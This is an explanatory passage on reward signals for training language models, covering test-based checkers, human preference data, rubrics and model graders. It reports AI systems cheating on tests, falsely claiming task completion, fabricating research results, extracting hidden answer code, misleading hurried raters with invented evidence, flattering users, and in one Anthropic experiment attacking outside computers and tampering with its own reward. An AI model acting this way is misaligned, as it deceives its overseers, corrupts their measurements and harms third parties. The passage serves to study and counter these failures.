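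A larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. A PR, or pull request, is the usual way to submit a patch (a proposed change to the code), and merging it into "main" adds it to the project. Four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scores 50%.

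Even with this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' test scores were on average 24 points higher than their corrected acceptance scores. Some patches broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others worked but were badly written. A patch that works but is badly written is a false pass if the goal is code that a project would accept, but not if the goal is only to fix the bug. So the number of false passes depends on the developer's goal, which isn't specified in the tests.

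METR is cautious about what this means for the models' ability. The models had only one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Acceptance also seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1) when METR counted only models that were the best available when released.

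METR's maintainers found few false fails. They read 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a patch worth accepting for only one problem, or 3.7%. The sample is small enough that the true rate could be nearly 20%, which is still far below OpenAI's 59.4%. But OpenAI's engineers judged whether a problem's tests or description were unfair, while the maintainers judged whether they would accept a particular patch. Because a patch can fail an unfair test and also be bad, fixing the tests would recover fewer patches than OpenAI's figure might suggest, at least for the models in METR's study.

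### Reward hacking

Most of the errors described so far could happen by accident. Reward hacking means getting a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. A model that learns to write a special case for each test, or to find the answer key, will get false passes whenever it can. Models can also exploit reward models and language-model graders.

A checker that only inspects the result gives an honest solution and a hack the same reward. If the hack is easier to find, the model will find it more often and training will reinforce it more. On a hard task, the honest solution may never appear in a group of attempts, and then only the hack gets rewarded.

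Impossible tasks make hacking easy to measure, since no honest attempt can succeed. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two rates from system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples. The two rates measure different behaviours, so they don't show which model is more honest. They also overstate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use, where most tasks have a solution. But Bowkis and colleagues note that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and developers most want to use the models on hard tasks.

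GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released after GPT-5.5, has the same problem. OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, as R&D World reported.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon

METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates this by giving the model tasks of many lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

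METR calculated the result in three ways, which differ only in the treatment of these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while the highest would put it far ahead of every other model.

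None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting cheats as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why the interval is so wide. Long tasks were already scarce. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

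METR does not consider any of the numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmarks and the general trend that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. That conclusion relied partly on scores OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the post, although METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

Even the 11.3-hour estimate depends on METR having caught the cheating, because any cheating it missed would count as a success. METR had access to the model's unedited written reasoning, which many outside evaluators do not have.

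### Wider misbehaviour

A model that exploits faulty tests may have learned only which tests are faulty, or it may have learned something more general, such as to get a high score by any available means. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) investigated this at Anthropic in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus, the company's series of large models, on 80 environments that they knew to be hackable and that had been built for real training, not for the experiment. They consider the result a plausible picture of what ordinary training would produce if a company made no serious effort to prevent hacking.

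The model learned to hack its reward in training, and its misbehaviour spread to situations unlike those in training. In simulated security tests, it attacked outside parties' computers to obtain an answer key, even after describing those computers as real. It had never carried out an unauthorised attack before the training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it gave advice on building biological weapons when a grader appeared likely to reward this. Its written reasoning during these actions focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well.

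The model behaved well when no grader was apparent or when misbehaving would not have earned a reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought rewards beyond the task at hand. This is reassuring about its goals, but it makes testing harder, because ordinary tests of behaviour barely revealed a problem.

The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for recent security incidents involving AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR investigated that August and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. The experiment shows that training on hackable tasks can produce this behavior, but it cannot show that such training caused the real incident.

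### Remedies

Keeping the tests hidden prevents the simplest hack, which is to write code that handles only the tested cases. In its 2025 study, METR confirmed that no submission did this. But in several runs, a model found the original programmer's solution on the public website that hosted the project, and METR had to discard those runs. Hiding the tests also did not stop GPT-5.2 from remembering a project's history. GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

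Hiding the tests also hurts honest attempts. The tests for the diagram task require a function named `get_annotation`, which a model could read for itself if it had access to them. When the tests are hidden, the description has to state every requirement they check, and the audits found that many descriptions do not.

Better test coverage catches more incomplete solutions, but a programmer who adds tests can also add requirements that were not part of the task, as happened with the mathematical function whose tests covered three bugs. OpenAI's standard is that tests should fully verify the required behaviour, ignore unimportant implementation details and resist shortcuts. These aims can conflict, because a stricter test rejects more shortcuts but also more unusual correct solutions. Some qualities, such as clear documentation, are difficult to test automatically.

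Developers can also revise a checker when they find faults, but SWE-bench's record is discouraging. Experts reviewed each problem three times in 2024, and the later audit still found 82 faulty ones. The replacement that OpenAI recommended in February 2026 lasted five months. This is partly because many faults only become visible once models are good enough to expose them. Nobody can tell that a test rejects good solutions until someone submits one that differs from the original. Better models do make audits easier, and OpenAI now uses them to inspect tests and failed attempts in far more depth than before. It also wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks for models, because tests from old projects were meant to check one particular change.

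Another remedy is to reward the model for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, for example because a file is missing or a test contradicts the description. The model then no longer has to cheat to earn a reward. Someone has to verify these reports, because otherwise the model could learn to call every difficult task impossible.

Qi and colleagues recommend that companies attack their own training environments to find weaknesses, and monitor what models do during training. They expect some hacking to happen anyway, so they also suggest methods that limit its consequences. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable there, so it is less likely to learn that cheating is acceptable elsewhere.

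If developers train a model to avoid whatever the monitor detects, it may stop hacking or it may learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. The detected rate falls in both cases. METR therefore regards GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly obvious misbehaviour as partly good news, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions.

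None of these remedies can permanently solve the problem for tasks like software engineering, where the tests cover only part of what people want and training keeps reinforcing whatever scores well. They can still help a lot. If better tests reduce the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.5%, and 1% of attempts are right, the share of rewarded attempts that are wrong falls from 83% to 33%. But developers tend to move on to harder tasks as models improve. If only one attempt in a thousand is right, the share that are wrong is 83% again, even with the better tests.

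## How people supply the signal: demonstrations and judgements

The maintainers who rejected working patches noticed faults that no test covered, such as badly written code. People can turn this kind of knowledge into a training signal by judging the model's attempts or by doing the task themselves for the model to copy.

### Imitating demonstrations

Training a model to copy demonstrations is imitation learning. For language models, the usual name is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to a set of prompts (the texts a model receives), and training minimises

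$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the response a person wrote, and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the model would produce exactly that response. This is next-token prediction on chosen examples, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often the demonstrators give each response, including the mistaken ones. Suppose demonstrators answer a kind of question correctly 80% of the time and make the same mistake the other 20%. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives it 0.99 is almost always right, but its average loss is 0.93, so training makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

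This tends to keep the model near the demonstrators' level, though it can sometimes do better. If the model in this example always gave its most probable answer, it would never make the mistake. A model that learns from many specialists may also cover more subjects than any one of them. Neither effect helps when most demonstrators are wrong or when nobody can do the task.

Good demonstrations are also expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that qualities such as tone, politeness and creativity are hard to capture in a single correct response. People often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. For some tasks, they can only compare. For example, people can't demonstrate how to move a robot whose body is nothing like a human's, but they can tell whether it fell over.

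### From comparisons to a reward model

To learn from judgements, developers show a person two attempts at the same task and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, which gives every attempt a score $r$, to predict these choices. The standard formula comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

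The left side is the probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 10 and 9 also give 73%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one wins.

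Training minimises $-\log P$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of the choice the person made. If A scores 1 higher than B, the loss is 0.31 when the person chose A and 1.31 when they chose B. Training on a choice of A widens the gap between the scores slightly, while training on a choice of B narrows it by more. Over many comparisons, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities best fit people's choices.

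The reward model can then score any number of new attempts without a person. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to maximise

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. The second term is a drift penalty, as in GRPO. A response that has become ten times as likely as it was costs $2.3\beta$, so it must earn at least that much extra reward to be worthwhile.

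Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log (\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ as the score of a response, puts this into the Bradley–Terry formula, and trains the language model on the comparisons. This is simpler and takes less compute, but the model learns from a fixed set of comparisons, and DPO still assumes that one score can summarise what people prefer.

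### From simulated robots to InstructGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this approach could train neural networks on fairly complex tasks. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. The reward model learned from their choices while the main model kept practising, and people then compared clips of its newer behaviour.

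OpenAI later used the method to train a language model, InstructGPT, to respond to general requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and then ranked the model's responses from best to worst.

| Task | Human signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 comparisons per task | Nearly as good as training on the real reward |
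| Seven Atari video games | 5,500 comparisons per game | Substantial learning on most games, failure to pass the first level of one |
| Simulated robot backflip | 900 comparisons, in under an hour | Repeated backflips with upright landings |
| InstructGPT | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 | Raters preferred it to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt and roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million across the 33,000 prompts. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

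Raters preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. GPT-3 had learned to continue web pages, not to follow instructions, so much of this gain probably came from getting the model to use abilities it already had. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations produced part of the gain, and training on the rankings added more.

The team also found that after one pass through the demonstrations, the model's loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise, but further passes still improved its ratings from people. The loss measures how well the model predicts one contractor's wording, which is only one of many good ways to answer.

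### Judging each step

InstructGPT's raters judged whole responses, but people can also judge each step of a long piece of reasoning. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) gives the usual terms for the two kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is correct, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is correct. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step four, judging the result shows only that the solution failed, while judging the steps shows that the first three were sound and the fourth was not. Judging the steps can also expose a solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning.

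*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared labels on each step of a solution with labels on the final result, using mathematics problems. In its controlled comparison, a large process reward model replaced human labellers so that the same solutions could be labelled in several ways. Reward models trained on step labels did better at every amount of data than those trained on result labels. The researchers warned that an answer key may accept bad reasoning unusually often on their problems. But step labels also did better when the large model judged the results instead of an answer key. *TextualVerifier* (2025) puts the accuracy of the earlier paper's step-level method at 78.2% on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

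Human step labels are reliable but expensive, so researchers soon looked for substitutes. One method has a language model finish a solution many times from the same step and counts how many of the endings match the answer key. The step is probably sound if 9 of 10 endings are correct, and probably contains a mistake if none are. Other methods use formal verification tools to label steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programs that check whether each step has the required form.

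*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason in writing about a solution and then predict whether the solution's result is correct. The reward depends only on the prediction, but examining the steps accurately improves the prediction, so training also makes the model better at finding bad steps. Researchers have extended step-level checking beyond mathematics, for example to laboratory procedures in *BioPRM* (2026).

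Like any reward model, a process reward model can be wrong. *VeriGate* (2026) cites work in which models trained directly on such a model's scores learned to exploit its quirks without reasoning any better, and advises against using it as the main reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also weakened the case for paying people to label steps, because it learned to recheck its work when trained with answer keys alone.

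### Random and systematic error

InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some disagreement comes from random error, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong response. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious.

Using more raters reduces random error. If each rater independently picks the better response 73% of the time, a majority of three is right 82% of the time and a majority of nine is right 93% of the time. Training a reward model on many comparisons has a similar effect, because random mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel.

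Systematic errors are mistakes that raters tend to share, so adding raters does not remove them. Suppose a wrong answer fools 65% of people. A majority of three raters will accept it 72% of the time, and a majority of nine 83% of the time. The reward model then learns to score such answers highly, and more data strengthens this error.

Agreement between raters is weak evidence that they are right. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the judgements of some of their contractors and tested them on the judgements of the others. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the first group to 69.6% on the second, so the reward models had learned preferences that the other contractors shared. But the test could not detect a mistake that all the contractors made.

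Statisticians can give each rater a reliability parameter, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A parameter of 0 means that the rater chooses at random, and raising it from 1 to 2 turns a 73% preference into an 88% preference. This gives careless raters less influence. But if the only evidence of reliability is agreement with the other raters, the method also gives less influence to the one expert who notices a common mistake.

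Raters can also disagree without error because they want different things. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the question of whether a reward model should represent the average person, a particular group or each individual. If two groups have opposite tastes, an average score may suit neither.

### Optimising too hard against a reward model

A reward model can mislead training even if its raters never make mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing human raters with a large "gold" reward model and treating its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices, then optimised language models to score well on the smaller models. In what they call over-optimisation, the smaller models' scores kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

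They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. The gold score followed a different formula in each case:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the model's distance from its starting point. The constant $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight, sets how quickly that gain disappears. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, best-of-$n$ sampling reaches its highest gold score at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples. At $d = 4$ the gain is gone, and beyond that the responses are worse than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data on up to 1,000 samples and used it to predict results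 for up to 60,000.

The researchers think the true score falls mainly because the language model moves towards responses unlike any the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after extra length has stopped helping. Random noise in the reward model's scores would not normally explain the fall alone. If the noise were well-behaved, some of the optimisation would go into selecting responses that the noise had scored too highly, but the true score would still rise.

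Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 work found no explicit law for the effect of more data. In these experiments, the drift penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

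Collecting fresh judgements during training is a better remedy, because people can then compare the new kinds of response that training has produced. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning, a model playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies.

DPO leaves out the reward model but can still over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described such methods well, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Correcting for the length of responses did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

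### Convincing the rater

The gold model was right by definition, so Gao and colleagues could not measure what happens when raters are wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's work on two tasks with known answers. The model either answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, or wrote a program. People had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct judgements.

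The researchers trained models with about 7 billion parameters in three ways. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgements of similar answers and another trained on the public's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had shown that people often checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

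| Training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong attempts accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easiest programming tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less when they defended wrong answers. In one example, a model supported its answer with made-up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and they often passed every test the rater wrote.

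The raters spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not simply become lazy. The flaws in the reward seem responsible, because models trained on actual correctness did improve and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

However, raters had only three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. Most people would need around fifteen minutes to read that much, so the raters had to rely heavily on the model's argument. For the programming result, a simple checker also replaced the reward model. The study is good evidence that training can exploit hurried raters, but the error rates may be quite different for experts with plenty of time. Wen and colleagues did not test raters of different abilities.

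Human judgements can also favour flattery. A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 showed that user approval can help produce a flattering model, and that people who try such a model before release may like it. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list flattery, which they call sycophancy, among the biases that reward designers need to reduce. The error is systematic, so collecting more thumbs-up ratings from the same users would not correct it.

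Newer models are also much more persuasive than the ones in the 2024 study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses.

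Much of the advantage seems to come from providing a lot of information quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments that fit this explanation. A large 2025 study found that the amount of factual content mattered more than tailoring the message to the person or using a bigger model, although the evidence on tailoring is mixed.

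These experiments measured whether people changed their minds, not whether they accepted false claims, and providing relevant facts is often a good way to persuade someone. In training, however, a rater cannot check twenty facts in a few minutes. If a wrong answer with twenty claims is more convincing than a correct answer with three, raters will prefer the wrong one and training will reward it. More time, access to sources and raters who know the subject should all reduce this error, but they make each judgement more expensive.

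### What people can judge and checkers cannot

Despite these errors, human judgement can supply a signal for many tasks that have no automatic checker, such as writing a short story or a tactful email. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the requests in InstructGPT's data, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering, which are easier to score automatically. Developers now often have language models judge open-ended work, but people still have to decide the criteria.

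People can also reward useful behaviour that a programmed reward misses. In the 2017 experiments, raters were told to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot stood upright. The programmed reward also included a bonus for standing upright, but the human judgements worked better. In a racing game, the score rewarded overtaking other cars, which an untrained model almost never managed by chance. Raters tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the model learned more from their judgements than a standard method learned from the score.

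In software, people can tell whether a program is what they meant to ask for. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that users read the code, watch it run and ask questions before they trust it, instead of relying on tests alone. Tests are even less informative when the same model writes the code and the tests, because one misunderstanding of the request can affect both. Someone who knows what the program is for then has to check the tests as well as the code.

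## Using models to apply human criteria automatically

People cannot read every attempt in a large training run. A reward model trained on past judgements can score the attempts instead, but its scores come without reasons, so developers cannot easily tell what it is rewarding. Many developers now write their criteria as a rubric, a list of items that a good attempt should satisfy, and use a language model, called a model grader in this role, to mark every attempt against it.

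### From a rubric to a reward

Suppose someone taking the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether they can also take ibuprofen. A small rubric for this question might have four items, weighted by importance. The last two columns show how a grader might mark two answers.

| Item | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | 1 | 0 |
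| Tells the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Names a safer painkiller | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **5/11 = 0.45** | **6/11 = 0.55** |

The grader reads the question, the answer and the items, and gives each item a 1 or a 0. The reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, calculate it as

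$$R = \frac{w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_K s_K}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_K}$$

where $K$ is the number of items, $w_k$ is the weight of item $k$ and $s_k$ is its mark. GRPO then compares the rewards of several answers to the same question, just as it does with scores from a checker.

Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, but writing one for each of tens of thousands of training questions would take experts too long. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) used the language model DeepSeek-R1 to turn each request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight, each meant to cover one essential requirement. If a user asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel", "Is the response engaging?" would be a bad item because the user didn't ask for that.

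In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) used a small amount of expert time to build an automatic grader, which they used to train a model to rewrite users' questions as better search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted items, such as whether the rewrite kept the important names and numbers. They checked the grader against expert labels it had not seen, then used it unchanged throughout training.

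The reward combined the rubric marks with a program's measure of whether the search found passages containing a known answer. Rewards differed within 44% of the groups of attempts, compared with 6.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, so GRPO could learn from many more questions. Search results improved by up to 6% on one measure. But the program's part of the reward also gave partial credit, so the gain cannot be attributed to the rubric alone.

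### Results of rubric training

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made this approach widely known. It reported that training on rubric marks worked better than training on a single overall score from a model grader. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) later used the method as a baseline for short fiction. After rubric training, a small model with 4 billion parameters beat its untrained version in 57.5% of comparisons, a modest improvement. Another language model, GPT-5.2, chose the better story in each comparison.

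IFEval is a test of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a banned word. Dash and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on similar requests using only generated checklists and a model grader, and kept the exact checking program for comparison.

| Training reward | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.89% |
| Checklist, grader with 20 billion parameters | 84.20% |
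| Checklist, grader with 120 billion parameters | 85.00% |
| Exact checking program | 88.92% |

The larger grader raised the score by 11.1 points, about three quarters of the gain from the exact program. Training the model to imitate responses written by the larger grader raised it only to 81.93%. These requirements are unusually easy to put in a checklist, so the result is weak evidence about tasks such as fiction, where a story can satisfy every item and still be dull.

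### The cost of partial credit

In the warfarin example, answer B scores higher than answer A even though B omits the most important warning, so training would make answers like B more likely. Raising the warning's weight from 5 to 10 would reverse the order, giving A a score of 0.63 and B 0.38, but someone would have to notice the problem first.

Averaging also reduces the effect of random marking errors. If the grader's errors on different items are independent, the variance of the average of $K$ marks is at most $1/(4K)$. This limit is 0.25 for a single overall verdict and about 0.04 for a six-item checklist.

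Dash and colleagues measured both effects. Their smaller grader accepted 87% of the items that a response satisfied, but also 28% of those it did not. A response that meets two of three requirements deserves 0 under a strict standard, but its average reward from this grader would be (0.87 + 0.87 + 0.28)/3 = 0.67. When the same grader gave one verdict on the whole response, it wrongly accepted only 34% of bad responses, for an average reward of 0.34. The checklist is therefore worse on this near miss, even though its marks vary less.

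If the response meets only one requirement, its average reward is 0.48. In that case the checklist has the smaller mean squared error, about 0.29 compared with 0.34, because its marks vary less. Partial credit does the most harm on near misses, which probably make up more of a model's failures as the model improves.

In training with the smaller grader, checklists raised the IFEval score 3.4 points more than overall verdicts did. With the larger grader, overall verdicts did slightly better (85.58% against 85.00%). A developer with a strong grader may therefore gain little from a checklist, at least on requests like these. One compromise is to give a reward of 1 only when every item passes and to multiply partial scores by a constant below 1. With a constant of 0.5, a response that meets two of three items earns 0.33 instead of 0.67.

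### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some questions have a correct answer, but a simple program cannot reliably check whether the model's answer matches it. Developers can have a model grader compare the two instead. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, a method that needs neither a program nor a grader.

The model first writes its reasoning $z$ about a question $x$. The training procedure then puts the reference answer $y^*$ after the reasoning and calculates how probable the model considers it. That probability is the reward:

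$$R(z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

Suppose the reference answer is "mitochondria". If the model gives this word a probability of 0.8 after one line of reasoning and 0.1 after another, the rewards are 0.8 and 0.1. Training makes the first line of reasoning more likely, and makes the reference answer more likely to follow it.

When only one answer is acceptable, this reward equals the average score from an exact-match checker. A model that gives "mitochondria" a probability of 0.8 would write it in 80% of its attempts and score 0.8 on average. VeriFree calculates that average directly instead of estimating it from a few sampled answers, which removes some of the noise in the reward. Zhou and colleagues reported that it matched or beat training with a model grader on several tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

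The equivalence fails when an answer can take several forms. If the reference is $x(x+1)$ and the reasoning leads to $x^2+x$, the model may assign the reference a low probability and get little reward for being right. Long answers are also a problem because their probability is the product of the probabilities of all their tokens. An answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a probability of about 0.12. Dash and colleagues point out that such methods still require a known answer, so they cannot help with requests that have many good responses.

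### Training a grader for mathematical proofs

A proof has no short final answer to compare with an answer key, and mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary prose, which formal proof checkers cannot check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), DeepSeek trained a model to grade such proofs.

1. Experts marked proofs written by DeepSeek's models. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw got 0.
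2. DeepSeek trained a grader to list a proof's faults and then give a mark. The grader earned more reward the closer its mark was to the expert's.
3. A grader could still give the right mark while inventing the faults. DeepSeek therefore trained a second grader to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the mark, and added this check to the first grader's reward.
4. The first grader's marks then became the reward for a model that writes proofs. This model also had to assess its own proof, and it earned more for admitting a fault than for claiming that a faulty proof was correct.

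As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder to find, and the grader needed new examples. DeepSeek ran the grader many times on each new proof and used the second grader to confirm the faults the first one reported. In the last rounds, these automatic labels replaced the experts' marks. The finished model reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

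That result is strong evidence that a learned grader can support training in mathematics. Proofs suit the method because a fault is usually easy to confirm once somebody has pointed it out. However, if both graders consistently miss a fault, the flawed proof enters the training data automatically labeled as correct.

Later work has trained graders for other kinds of mathematical answer. *Reasoning over Mathematical Objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trains a grader to judge whether two complicated expressions or structures are equivalent. It uses the current model's own attempts as training data, so that the grader trains on answers similar to those it will have to grade.

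### Empty answers and generous graders

Model graders make mistakes that few people would. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that graders comparing a response with a reference answer sometimes accepted a response that was only a colon, or only an opening such as "Thought process:". The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training stopped answering questions and produced only such openings. They reduced it by training a grader on responses cut off after the opening and labelled as wrong.

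A grader can also become too generous, especially when a model grades itself. In Soft-SVeRL, the variant after which Dash and colleagues named their paper, the model being trained also marks the checklists for its own responses. Training can then raise the reward either by improving the responses or by making the model more likely to answer "yes" to every item. Without safeguards, the IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

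The researchers stabilised training by giving the model marking exercises with known answers, adding examples from its current responses and penalising "yes" marks on responses that had failed overall. They also had it mark each item eight times. The score then rose to 77.02%, still well below the 85.00% achieved with a separate large grader.

A fixed grader doesn't drift, but the model being trained can still learn to exploit it. Yang and colleagues, mostly at the data company Scale AI, trained an 8-billion-parameter model using a cheap grader, GPT-4o mini, to score its answers against medical rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, mark the model's answers to HealthBench questions. The stronger grader cost 20 times as much per token, too much to use on every training attempt.

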